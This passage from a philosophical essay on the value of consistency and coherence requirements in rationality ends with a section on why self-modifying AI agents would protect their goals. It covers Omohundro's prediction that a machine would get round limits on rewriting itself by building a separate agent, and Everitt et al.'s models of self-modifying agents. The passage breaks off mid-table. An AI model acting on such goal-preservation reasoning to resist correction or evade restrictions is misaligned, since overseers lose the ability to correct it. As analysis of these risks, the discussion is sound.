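A more attractive defence starts from integrity, in the old sense of being whole. Soares (2016), in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, calls consistency a virtue, and many people would agree that a life goes better when a person's actions fit their beliefs. A man who lectures his children on honesty and cheats at cards seems to be missing something, even if nobody catches him and it never troubles him. On this view, consistency is part of a good life rather than a means to one. Falk and Zimmermann (2011) go further in *Preferences for Consistency*, an economics paper on why people stick to what they have said or done. They claim that nobody can form a sense of identity without continuity in their actions or statements.

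However, integrity seems to be worth more in some people than in others. If the card cheat became consistent by giving up on honesty and teaching his children to cheat, few people would think his life had improved. A defender can answer that consistency is good for its own sake only when the commitments are worth having. That is reasonable, but it means the agent has to judge its commitments before it can know what their consistency is worth.

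### Carlsmith on contradictions

Anyone who believes in objective moral truths has a reason to remove contradictions from their ethics, since contradictory claims can't all be true. People who don't believe in such truths may say that they simply like their values to be consistent. Carlsmith compares this preference to a hobby, like stamp collecting, that some people have and others don't.

He tests the idea on three claims:

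1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. It is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Each claim is plausible, but they contradict one another. If consistency is one value among many, a person who accepts all three can weigh the discomfort of the contradiction against the pleasure of the suit, and may decide to tolerate the contradiction.

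Carlsmith replies that ethicists don't treat avoiding contradiction as one value to weigh against others, and are right not to. Suppose a shopper has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it. It would be odd to tell her that consistency is one more thing to consider, because she will either buy the suit or not, whatever she values. A policy of doing both "just isn't a thing". He thinks the same is true of more general policies, such as always giving everyone equal consideration while also being especially helpful to one's friends. Someone who claims not to mind being inconsistent therefore still can't do both.

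Soares's conflict is close to this last example. If a friend and a stranger both need his only free hour, he can't give the whole hour to both. He would have to choose between them even if he had no wish to resolve inconsistencies.

Carlsmith's argument shows that people have to choose between incompatible actions whether or not they value consistency. They can still value consistency in their attitudes, which can conflict even where actions can't. The shopper can't both own the suit and not own it, but she can intend each in turn, buying it in the morning and returning it in the afternoon. She might dislike having conflicting intentions for its own sake, apart from the bus fares, and be willing to pay something to resolve the conflict.

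Carlsmith also distinguishes contradictions from preference cycles. Someone really can have the cyclic preferences about people and lizards. She can say which world she prefers in every pair, and she will do something if she has to choose among all three. A liking for consistency could matter here, but she has to decide whether it is stronger than the preference she would give up. Ethicists who treat transitivity as a fixed rule need it to override every other consideration, and a personal liking for transitive preferences can't easily justify that in someone who also likes other things.

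One could drop the fixed rule and weigh transitivity against everything else one values. Carlsmith considers this reply, but still finds a brute preference for structure "too dry and thin" to set against suffering, death or joy, at least without a richer account of why structure matters. His objection partly reflects his own reactions, and Soares may react differently. But anyone who gives this reply has to say how much of everything else they would sacrifice for transitivity.

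### How much weight?

A small change to the earlier utility function makes this easier to work out. Let

Total value = V + w × C

The weight on consistency is now w, and C can take any value from 0 to 1 because goals can be partly consistent. V represents the agent's other values as the agent currently judges them.

V uses the agent's present judgement. If the agent gives up painting, the loss counts against the decision because the agent still cares about painting when it decides. If V used the agent's judgement after it had stopped caring, dropping a goal would seem to involve no loss.

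Suppose the agent's goals conflict, and it has three options: leave them alone, carefully narrow them so that they fit together better, or drop one of them altogether.

| Option | V | C | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 50 | Total if w = 200 | Total if w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 135 | 240 | 450 |
| Repair with care | 98 | 0.9 | 98 | 143 | 278 | 548 |
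| Drop a goal | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | 110 | 260 | 560 |

Careful repair lowers V by 2 and raises C by 0.2, so the agent prefers it to leaving things alone when w is above 10. Dropping the goal lowers V by a further 38 and raises C by a further 0.1, so the agent prefers it to repair when w is above 380. An agent with a weight between 10 and 380 therefore chooses careful repair, which is sensible. Above 380, it gives up a goal it cares about a great deal to remove the last 0.1 of inconsistency.

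With a weight of 380, going from no consistency to complete consistency would be worth almost four times as much as everything the agent currently gets from its other values. A defender could fairly say that nobody cares about consistency that much.

But the threshold depends on which options the agent has. If it doesn't know how to repair its goals carefully, it can only leave them alone or drop one, and it will drop one at any weight above about 133. Minor goals are even less safe, because the agent drops a goal whenever w times the gain in C exceeds the loss in V. Suppose it has ten hobbies, each worth 3, and giving up any one of them would raise C by 0.02. An agent with a weight of 200 gains 4 and loses 3 each time, so it gives up all ten.

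This also makes it hard to answer Carlsmith by raising the weight w. For consistency to act as a hard constraint, w would have to be so large that no loss in V could outweigh even a small gain in C. An agent with that weight would drop any goal if doing so increased C.

### Consistency by subtraction

An agent with fewer goals has fewer possible conflicts. Ten goals make 45 pairs. If each pair has a 5 per cent chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the chance that all ten goals fit together is only about 10 per cent. With three goals the chance is about 86 per cent, and with one goal no conflict is possible.

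An agent with no goals at all is perfectly consistent. If it is indifferent between all outcomes, its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number represents them. For the same reason, an agent can break a preference cycle by becoming indifferent between the options in it.

This is a worse problem than an occasional bad trade, because C gives the same score to very different ways of becoming consistent. Someone can resolve the puzzle about the suit by deciding that they must give the money to save the distant child, by finding a moral difference between near and distant children, or by deciding that they may let the nearby child drown. Any of these could raise C to 1, even though the last is appalling for reasons that only V captures.

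In *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, Soares describes a human version of the problem, which he calls false consistency. A person has conflicting thoughts or desires and silences all but one of them to be consistent. In one example, Alice presses Bob to help her with her homework. Bob doesn't want to but can't explain why, so he decides that the feeling doesn't count and agrees. The feeling remains and he becomes frustrated. In another example, Carol suggests five years in prison for a homeless person who steals $10,000. When someone asks her about a banker who steals $10,000,000, she first thinks of about ten years, but then remembers her earlier answer and says life.

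Carol may have had no inconsistency to fix. Five years and ten years conflict only if punishments should rise steeply with the sum stolen, and she hasn't considered whether she believes that. Bob hasn't become more consistent, because he still has the desire he is ignoring. An agent that could rewrite itself could delete the desire and avoid Bob's frustration. But if Bob's unease was a sign that Alice was taking advantage of him, an agent in his position would have deleted its only warning.

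Soares recommends assuming that each of the conflicting sides is there for a good reason, and negotiating between them until all are comfortable with the decision. Until there is time for that, he thinks people should do what is right and put up with being inconsistent. So someone can care about resolving inconsistencies, as he does, without putting that ahead of doing what is right.

### Three possible remedies

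The simplest way to protect the agent's goals is to give consistency a small weight. At a weight of 50, the agent in the table repairs its goals carefully and keeps the one it might have dropped. But it would still give up anything worth less than 5 to it for a gain of 0.1 in consistency, and that could include an old friendship it has neglected. A lower weight protects more of these minor goals, but below 10 the agent won't even make the careful repair.

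The agent could instead rank its options by V and use C only to break exact ties. It would then never give up anything else it valued for consistency. But it would not change its goals in the example, because 100 is more than 98, and it would hardly ever use C, because exact ties are rare.

An agent that uses consistency only to break ties between equally good options is better described as valuing it for its own sake, but by a vanishingly small amount. It prefers the more consistent option and has no further reason for doing so. By the test in the first section, it doesn't value consistency for its own sake, because it would give up nothing to get it, but that test seems slightly too strict here.

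A tie-breaker would matter more to an agent with incomplete preferences if the agent also used C wherever V gave no ranking. Unfortunately, C would then sometimes favour dropping a goal. Suppose an agent can't say whether it would rather keep up both painting and music, which compete for its evenings, or paint every evening and give up music. Consistency would then lead it to give up music.

A more promising approach would count consistency only among the goals that the agent already has. To score an option, the agent would ask how well its original goals would fit together if it took that option. Deleting a goal would no longer raise the consistency score, because the original goals would conflict as much as before. Deleting a goal would be worth 60 + 0.7w, which is less than the 100 + 0.7w from keeping every goal, however large w is. The original formula also discourages an agent from taking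 up new interests, because they might conflict with its old ones, and this change would remove that effect.

But careful repair also changes the agent's goals. If the agent scores only its original goals, repair adds no consistency either, and w doesn't affect the choice. If it allows some changes, it needs a rule to distinguish adjusting a goal from abandoning it, and a loose rule is easy to get around. An agent that may weaken a goal by a tenth of its current strength at each step can reduce it to less than a tenth of its original strength in 22 steps. The agent could prevent this by always comparing its goals with the ones it started with, but it would then place terminal value on keeping its goals as well as on their consistency.

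### Do people want consistency for itself?

Psychologists have found that people differ in how much they want to be consistent. *Preference for Consistency* (Cialdini, Trost and Newsom, 1995) introduced the questionnaire that most later work uses. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with eighteen statements. Some are about wanting one's own actions and beliefs to fit together, some about wanting to look consistent to others, and some about wanting other people to be consistent. Someone who cares about being consistent but not about looking consistent can therefore agree with the first group and disagree with the second.

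Cialdini and his co-authors compared people's scores with their behaviour in well-known experiments on consistency. One involved the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Another involved cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to change an attitude to fit something they have just done. People with high scores showed the expected effects, while people with low scores largely did not. Theories that assumed a general human need for consistency therefore described some people much better than others.

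Later studies have mostly supported the link with behaviour. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) noted earlier evidence that the foot-in-the-door technique works better on people with a strong preference for consistency. It also described a reverse effect, in which agreeing to the first request leads people to refuse the second. According to *Preference for consistency as a moderator of the low-ball technique* (2023), people with a low preference for consistency are more susceptible to the opposite technique, which starts with a large request followed by a smaller one. *The single-item need for consistency scale* reduced the questionnaire to one question and tested it in three studies with about 1,000 people, including a comparison with the original scale and a retest after four months.

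None of this shows that high scorers want consistency as an end. In *A validation study of the preference for consistency scale*, Nail and colleagues (2001) define the preference as the value some people place on traits such as stability, predictability and reliability, all of which are useful. *When consistency is a virtue* proposes that people who dislike uncertainty prefer consistent information because it protects their sense of knowing things. If so, they want consistency as a means to certainty.

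The preference for consistency may not be a single preference. *The Inconsistency of the Preference For Consistency*, a paper from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, separates a preference for consistency among one's own actions and attitudes from a preference for agreement with people one likes. In three studies, the preference for agreement made people adapt more to a likable partner's attitude, while the preference for consistency within oneself made them adapt less. Two people could therefore both have high overall scores but behave quite differently in the same conversation.

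Falk and Zimmermann offer the clearest account of how someone could pay for consistency without wanting it for itself. Their model adds a second term to ordinary utility, as V + wC does, but this term represents a reputation for strength and certainty. A person chooses Red or Blue in public, twice. Some people know which colour is best for them, and others have only unreliable hints. Suppose a person of the second kind gets a first hint of Red, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and chooses Red. They then get a second hint of Blue, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The probability that Red is best is now

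(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

If choosing the best colour is worth 1, switching to Blue would raise the person's expected payoff by about 0.45. But switching would also reveal that they had been unsure, since people who know their best colour never switch. If half the population know, observers who see the person stick with Red will think there is an even chance that they know too. In the model, the person will stick with Red if being thought certain is worth at least 0.91 to them. An observer who sees them give up money to be consistent could easily conclude that they value consistency for its own sake.

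Two of the paper's experiments support this account. In the first, people made repeated estimates, and others then used those estimates to pick someone for a further task. More consistent estimators were more likely to be picked, and people were more consistent in this treatment than in one where consistency could not help them get picked. In the second, some people committed to an estimate before they received helpful information. Their final estimates were further from that information than those of people who had made no commitment, and they earned less as a result.

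The first experiment is good evidence that people want consistency partly because of what others will think of them. It doesn't rule out a direct taste for consistency as well, because that taste could be equally present in both treatments. Other economists, including Erik Eyster and Leeat Yariv, have built models that assume such a taste. Falk and Zimmermann also allow that people may be their own audience, looking back on their choices to judge what sort of person they are. This comes close to the ideal of integrity, but even then people want consistency because it supports a good opinion of themselves.

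People who act to remove an inconsistency may want to get rid of the discomfort it causes. In an experiment on environmental behaviour, *Consistent or inconsistent* found that people made to feel inconsistent reported more negative emotion than a control group (an average rating of 2.66 against 1.93) and less positive emotion. Yet they did not differ significantly from the others in how they intended to behave, so people can evidently dislike inconsistency without doing much about it.

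In experiments on choice blindness, researchers give people false feedback about what they chose, and some people don't notice the inconsistency. *The right face at the wrong place* notes that a stronger preference for consistency did not seem to affect how often people caught the error. It also cites evidence that people try to respect abstract principles of rationality, including consistency, when they make choices.

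An experiment closer to the test in the first section would ask people to rank options in private, show them any cycle in their rankings, and let them pay a little to remove it. Nobody else would see the rankings, and nobody would act on them. Some people would probably pay, but the researchers would still need to find out whether those people would also have paid for a pill that stopped the cycle from bothering them.

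## Consistency as a requirement of rationality

Nora intends to be at her sister's birthday dinner in Leeds on Friday evening. She also intends to be at a concert in London that evening, and she knows she can't do both. It is only Monday, so she hasn't bought a ticket or let anyone down. She doesn't care whether her plans are consistent. Yet most people would say she is making some kind of mistake.

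According to the third view of consistency, she has broken a rule of rationality. The rule applies to her whether or not she values it, and whether or not breaking it leaves her worse off. In the same way, "we was" breaks a rule of grammar even if the speaker doesn't care about grammar.

### Coherence requirements

Nora has broken a coherence requirement, a rule that forbids certain combinations of attitudes. She broke the requirement of consistent intentions, which forbids intending X, intending Y and believing that doing X rules out doing Y, all at the same time. One can also read the rule against cyclic preferences as a coherence requirement.

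Another requirement connects ends to means. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives a careful statement of it. Rationality requires of a person that she intend M if

- she intends E,
- she believes that E will happen only if M does, and
- she believes that M will happen only if she now intends it.

The last condition allows for cases in which the means will happen anyway. The Queen has to be awake at six to catch a ten o'clock plane, but she will already be up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six. The word "now" also matters, because if Nora trusts herself to book a train on Thursday, she can intend on Monday to be in London without yet intending to book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the philosopher Joseph Raz's suggestion that, with these conditions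 in place, people may rarely get the chance to break the rule.

Nora can want to be in both cities, even after she has made up her mind. She can reserve a seat on each train while she decides. She breaks the requirement only if she intends both trips, because intending a trip means having settled on going.

### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers disagree about whether the rule determines which attitude Nora should change. They have two ways of stating it:

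- **Narrow scope:** if Nora intends to be in Leeds and believes the trips clash, then rationality requires her not to intend to be in London.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires Nora not to have the combination of intending Leeds, intending London and believing the trips clash.

The narrow rule requires the agent to drop a particular intention, while the wide rule forbids only the combination, so she can comply by dropping any part of it.

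The narrow rule works badly for Nora because it requires her to drop her intention to be in London if she intends to be in Leeds, and vice versa. She would have to drop both intentions, though dropping either one would resolve the conflict.

The narrow rule has a worse problem with means and ends. Suppose Nora intends to poison a rival and must buy the poison first. Given that plan, the narrow rule requires her to intend to buy it. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, then Nora ought to intend to buy poison just because she has decided to kill someone. Philosophers call this bootstrapping because her decision would create its own justification. The wide rule avoids this problem because she can also comply by giving up the murder.

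Broome compares inferring the narrow rule from the wide one to a familiar fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Nora is an aunt, she has a niece or nephew. But if she is an aunt, it doesn't follow that she necessarily has a niece or nephew, because her sister might never have had children.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes the symmetry objection to the wide rule. Nora could comply by cancelling London, by cancelling Leeds, or by persuading herself that she can attend both. All three would satisfy the rule equally, but the last is clearly less rational than the others. Another asymmetry arises with means and ends, because giving up an end can look more like escaping the rule than obeying it.

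A defender can reply that several rules apply to Nora at once. If she persuades herself that she can get from Leeds to London in ten minutes, she satisfies the rule about intentions but breaks the rule that she should believe what her evidence supports. This seems an adequate answer for beliefs, but it means that the wide rule only identifies the clash as a fault, and Nora has to look elsewhere to decide how to end it.

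### Kolodny's case against the requirement

A person's attitudes can be perfectly coherent and still be ones that nobody should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and therefore intends to press the button. So someone who has broken a rule of coherence can still ask why they should obey it.

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008) that people have no reason to make their intentions consistent as such. He claims that the apparent demand for consistency comes from the reasons for and against particular intentions. Suppose Nora promised to be at the dinner, and the concert in London is nothing special. Then she ought not to intend to be in London, which explains what is wrong with her plans without any rule about consistency.

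This simple explanation fails if the dinner and the concert are equally good. There is then nothing wrong with Nora intending to go to either one, but there is still something wrong with her intending to go to both.

A better version compares whole patterns of intention. The encyclopedia's entry, which Kolodny wrote with John Brunero, sets out an argument of this kind for means and ends. Suppose Nora has dropped Leeds and intends to be in London. She believes she will get there only if she now intends to book a seat, but she doesn't intend to book one. The argument then runs as follows:

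1. Either her evidence fails to support this belief, in which case the belief is at fault, or she ought to have it.
2. Since she doesn't intend to book, she ought to believe that she doesn't.
3. She therefore ought to believe that she won't be in London.
4. If so, she has no reason to intend to be there, because the intention is pointless.
5. There is some reason against having any intention, since keeping one takes attention and effort.
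6. So as long as she doesn't intend to book, she has more reason to drop the intention to be in London than to keep it.

Nora may have most reason to intend both to book and to go. But if her belief is sound, intending to go without intending to book is never her best combination of intentions. The premises are about evidence, pointlessness and downsides, and none depends on the claim that consistency matters.

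The same approach works for the two cities. Suppose the dinner is worth 10 to Nora, the concert is worth 8, and maintaining each intention takes away 1. If she intends only to be in Leeds and gets there, she ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. If she intends both, she can still attend only one, so she ends up with at most 10 − 2 = 8. She therefore does better with the single intention even if the double one gets her to the dinner. If the Leeds train is unreliable, she can consistently plan to go to Leeds if it runs and to London if it doesn't.

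The second premise is a weak point. Nora might not notice that she has failed to form an intention to book, and it isn't obvious that she ought to notice.

A more serious difficulty is that people seem to put something right whenever they end an inconsistency, even in the wrong way. Suppose Nora cancels Leeds, breaking a promise she ought to keep, but her plans for Friday are now consistent. Kolodny's argument concerns the intentions she ought to have, which she still lacks, so it doesn't seem to explain what she has put right.

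The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a quick answer. Someone who ought to post a letter also ought, in a sense, to either post it or burn it, because posting it is one way to do that. If she burns it, she has done something she ought to do. Similarly, Nora ought to intend only Leeds, so she ought to intend only one of the two trips, and now she does. But this reasoning makes it far too easy to do something right. By the same logic, she ought to either intend only Leeds or remain inconsistent, which she could do by changing nothing.

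Kolodny also explains why the requirement seems to have authority. A friend who points out the clash is drawing Nora's attention to something that, if she has thought about it, she already believes she has reason to do, such as cancelling London. This explanation is plausible for most people, but it doesn't cover someone who believes she ought to go to Leeds and cancels Leeds anyway, because she ends the clash by defying her own judgement.

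Nora may have fixed only a minor problem. She can now carry out all of her intentions, whereas before at least one was bound to fail. Some recent philosophers explain coherence as a matter of whether a person's attitudes can all succeed together. That account identifies a real defect in Nora's earlier plans, but it doesn't show that she had a reason to remove it in whichever way she liked. For example, a would-be poisoner whose plans can't succeed has no reason to improve them.

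If Kolodny is right, consistency has no authority of its own. Kolodny also questions whether a general tendency to be consistent makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, since a person can become consistent by dropping a good intention as easily as a bad one. This doubt applies less to money pumps, where breaking the cycle of preferences at any point stops the losses. Checking for consistency is still useful, because on Kolodny's own account an inconsistency is a sign that the agent ought to change something. Kolodny's view is also compatible with simply liking to have consistent plans.

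### Raz and Broome

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, also denies that adopting an end gives a person a reason to pursue it. He explains reasons for taking the means to an end by what he calls the facilitative principle. If Nora has an undefeated reason to be at the dinner, she has reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans that would get her there, such as taking the train or asking for a lift. She has this reason whether or not she intends to go. If she intends to poison someone, she has no reason to buy the poison.

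Yet people who ignore the means to their ends do seem irrational, however bad the ends are. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. In his view, her capacity to respond to reasons as she sees them has malfunctioned, perhaps only this once. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, describes the capacities involved as virtues of agency, which generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

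Consistency would then be a sign that a mind is working properly. Good eyesight is valuable because it generally helps people, though sometimes a person would be no worse off seeing badly. On Raz's view, Nora likewise has reason to be the sort of person who makes consistent plans, but she may have no reason to make these particular plans consistent. His view is close to treating consistency as a means, except that he values the capacity more than the consistent plans it produces. One objection is that a clash between plans seems to call for a response. Nora feels some pressure to change her plans, and saying that she is malfunctioning doesn't explain that pressure.

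*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's wider doubts about coherence. But Raz also argues against the wide-scope rule. Suppose the would-be poisoner has a reason either to give up the murder or to buy the poison. Buying the poison would comply with that reason. Raz concludes that she therefore has a reason to buy it, and that the wide-scope rule leads to bootstrapping after all.

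Broome answers with the example of someone who has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and could do so by eating the meal in front of her or by killing herself. She has a reason to eat but no reason to kill herself. Even if she had only a very slight reason to stay alive, avoiding hunger wouldn't count against it. So a reason to do one of two things is not always a reason to do each of them.

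Raz could insist that she does have a reason to kill herself, but one so weak that nobody would bother to mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply also helps his opponents, who could say that the poisoner has a reason to buy poison, but one so weak that it sounds odd to mention. The wide rule seems to survive in either case.

This shows only that Nora might have a reason to obey the rule. Convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand, but one can still ask whether they have a reason to do so, and Broome thinks the same question is open for rationality. He admits that he carelessly assumed in earlier work that people always have a reason to be rational. Broome (2005), in *Does rationality give us reasons?*, grants that people plausibly ought to have the faculty of rationality because it is useful, but denies that this gives them a reason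 to do each thing rationality requires. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, finds no satisfactory argument that they have such a reason. According to the philosopher Shackel, Broome accepts in his 2013 book that every requirement of rationality is itself a reason, though he rejects arguments for that claim.

### Does an agent need a goal of consistency?

If Broome is right about requirements, the requirement of consistency applies to Nora whether or not she values consistency. To satisfy it, she mainly needs to reason well. Broome describes reasoning as following a rule that operates on the contents of one's attitudes and produces a new attitude. Nora might start from the thoughts that she will be in Leeds on Friday and that she can't also be at a concert in London, and end by giving up her plan to go to the concert. She is thinking about where she can be on Friday, and need not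 think about consistency.

Giving Nora a goal of consistency might not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still refuses the conclusion. Similarly, Nora might intend to be in London and know that she must intend to book a seat, but never move from ends to means. If she adopts the further end of taking the means to her ends, she won't take the means to that end either. The philosopher Peter Railton concludes that means-end rationality can't be just another end.

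The argument is weaker when the clash is between trips to two cities. If Nora reliably takes the means to her ends but tolerates conflicting plans, a goal of consistency could lead her to cancel one of the trips. But she might adopt that goal and still intend to make both trips, and then the goal would conflict with her other intentions. An agent can act on a goal of consistency only if some consistency is already built into how it reasons.

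An agent that values consistency for its own sake may delete other goals to become more consistent. Treating consistency as a requirement also avoids this danger, because an agent that already meets the requirement can't meet it more fully by deleting goals. Once Nora has one plan for Friday, cancelling her plans for Saturday would gain her nothing. This matters most for agents that can rewrite their own goals. The wide rule still permits deletion, since Nora would also comply by cancelling both trips, but it gives her no motive to do so, and she has good reasons to go on one of them.

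### Consistency of intention and consistency of belief

If clashing intentions always involved contradictory beliefs, the fault would lie in the beliefs, and there would be no need for a separate rule about intentions. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, examines a proposal of this kind by Wallace. Suppose again that Nora intends to be in London but doesn't intend to book a seat. According to Wallace, she believes three things:

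- It is possible that she will be in London.
- This is possible only if she intends to book a seat.
- She does not intend to book a seat.

These can't all be true. Wallace includes the first because he thinks people can't intend what they believe to be impossible. Someone can want global warming to end immediately, for example, but can't intend it.

Brunero replies that Nora could end the contradiction in her beliefs without intending to book, just by coming to believe, falsely, that she intends to. Normally she would have to form the intention first and then come to believe she has it, so the demand to form it comes from somewhere other than her beliefs.

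He also questions what "possible" means. Nora could escape the contradiction by deciding that it is impossible for her to be in London, but that would be a kind of pretence, because she only has to book a seat. If "possible" means possible given her other intentions, she need not hold the first belief, since people often know that they aren't doing what their plans require.

Finally, she might forget about booking completely. She would then have no belief about whether she intends to book, and so no contradiction, but she would still be failing to take the means to her end.

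Wallace's proposal fits the original clash even less well. "It is possible that I will be in Leeds" and "it is possible that I will be in London" are consistent, even if Nora can't be in both. Other philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, which would give her contradictory beliefs about Friday. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he tends to ride on autopilot.

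Brunero therefore prefers Broome's approach, which applies to intentions directly, but he thinks consistent intentions are not enough for rationality either. Suppose Nora sees no reason to spend £150 on a ticket, intends to do so anyway out of weakness of will, and never considers whether the fare counts against the trip. Her intentions are consistent, but she reasons badly about means and ends.

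If the reduction had worked, an agent that cared only about having true beliefs would have had enough reason to avoid this kind of incoherence. Since the reduction seems to fail, defenders of coherence requirements have to base the authority of those requirements on practical considerations.

### Bratman on governing oneself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that people have an intrinsic reason to govern themselves, and that governing themselves requires being coherent. While Nora intends to be in both cities on Friday, it is hard to say what she has decided to do that day, and so hard to say that she is directing that part of her life. Since any incoherence is a failure of self-government, she has a reason to avoid it on every occasion, even when it would do her no harm.

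If Bratman is right, consistency is part of self-government, roughly as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata. It is therefore neither an ordinary means nor valuable in isolation. This makes his view hard to classify by the first section's test of what an agent would give up for consistency if everything else stayed the same. Nora can't become more consistent while her self-government stays the same. Her reasons for being consistent ultimately rest on the value of governing herself.

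Bratman's view has trouble with intentions that a person can't give up. Suppose Nora has promised her sister that she will come to dinner, but can't give up her intention to be in London or her belief that the two plans clash. She can then be consistent only by cancelling the dinner. If she has a reason to be consistent, she seems to have a reason to break her promise just because she can't give up the other plan. Bratman answers that someone who can't revise an intention isn't capable of self-government in that area, so the reason disappears. He accepts that the requirement to be consistent remains, so people sometimes have no reason to meet it.

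The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brunero's objection that people may not know they are stuck. Nora might think carefully about Friday, believe she is free to choose either city, and decide to cancel the dinner. That looks like self-government, so the unwanted reason would apply again.

Even a successful defence of this kind would cover only attitudes that a person has at the same time. If Nora decided on Monday to go to Leeds, switched to London on Tuesday and switched back on Wednesday, all without learning anything new, she would never have broken the rule against conflicting intentions. Raz would probably still find fault with her, because his standards of good deliberation include both the ability to stick with a conclusion and the ability to reconsider when appropriate. To know which ability to use on Tuesday, Nora would have to consider what she stands to lose by changing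 her mind.

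## Why an agent that can rewrite itself tends to keep its goals

If Nora cancels her plan to go to London, she may still wish she could be there. An agent that can edit itself could delete the wish along with the plan, and it could swap a difficult goal for an easy one whenever it liked. Many writers on artificial agents still expect such an agent to protect its goals, even if it doesn't care about stability at all.

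### The argument

An early version of this prediction comes from the computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains the reasoning with an imaginary machine whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. Something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It then reasons as follows:

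1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
2. It hasn't changed yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. If it switches, its future self will work on preserving ecosystems and make few paperclips.
4. If it doesn't switch, its future self will go on making paperclips.
5. Keeping the goal leads to more paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

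None of these steps assumes that the machine values stability for its own sake. Its utility function counts only paperclips. It wants to keep its goal as a means to something else, just as the brother wanted penicillin for his sister. Bostrom calls this a present instrumental reason to prevent changes, and he applies it only to final goals. The machine will drop a subgoal, such as buying steel from a particular supplier, when it learns of a better way to make paperclips.

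An agent's reason to keep its goals can be very strong, because a single edit affects everything it does afterwards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It then works against its old goal for as long as it exists. He therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before they edit anything, and to write out their goals explicitly to guide the edits that later versions make.

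Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal matters even more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if one copy stops running, as long as another copy has the same goal. But an agent that expects to do nothing after today and leave no successor has no instrumental reason to care what its goal will be tomorrow.

The paperclip machine's reason to keep its goal depends on results, so it also applies to workarounds that a direct aversion might miss. Omohundro considers programmers who try to stop a machine from rewriting itself by making it feel revulsion at any change to its source code. He expects the machine to build a separate agent to do the forbidden computations, or to add a new layer of software and modify that instead. The paperclip machine would object to a separate agent that used its resources to pursue ecosystems as much as to pursuing them itself, since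 either would mean fewer paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure, and then to pursue that, rather than simply to maximize paperclips.

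This is a fair answer, but it makes the second step of the argument true by definition, because whatever standard the machine finally uses counts as its goal. We can then learn little from the argument about a particular machine unless we already know that it has a definite goal and judges its options by it. People often don't fit this description. Bostrom suggests that they let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström attributes human flexibility about goals to confusion, and suggests that the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip machine may be an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

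Omohundro expects advanced systems to become more like the machine because he thinks any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited. Thornley disputes that claim, but the argument for keeping goals doesn't depend on it. An agent with gaps in its preferences has the same reason to keep its goal if it prefers the future in which it does.

### Three agents and their scores

The argument assumes that the agent judges its future by its present goal and foresees what a change would do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when either assumption fails. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which utility function to have at the next step. A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent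 adds up these scores, giving less weight to later ones.

Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at step t, and let hₖ be the history of actions and observations up to and including step k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower γ means that the agent cares less about the future. The paper defines three agents, each of which maximizes the expected value of a different sum:

- **Hedonistic:** Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ). The agent judges each step by the utility function it will have just afterwards.
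- **Ignorant:** Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ). The agent judges every step by its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if it would never change.
- **Realistic:** Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ). The agent also uses its present utility function throughout, but predicts its actions correctly, taking into account any changes it makes to itself.

A small example shows the difference. An agent that values paperclips makes 10 of them today whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more tomorrow. If it switches today to valuing cakes, it will make no paperclips tomorrow and 30 cakes. Each paperclip is worth 1 under the paperclip goal, each cake is worth 1 under the cake goal, and the agent cares equally about both days. (Dividing every number by 30 would bring the scores into the paper's range without changing any of the comparisons.)

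| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 30 = 30 | Switches |
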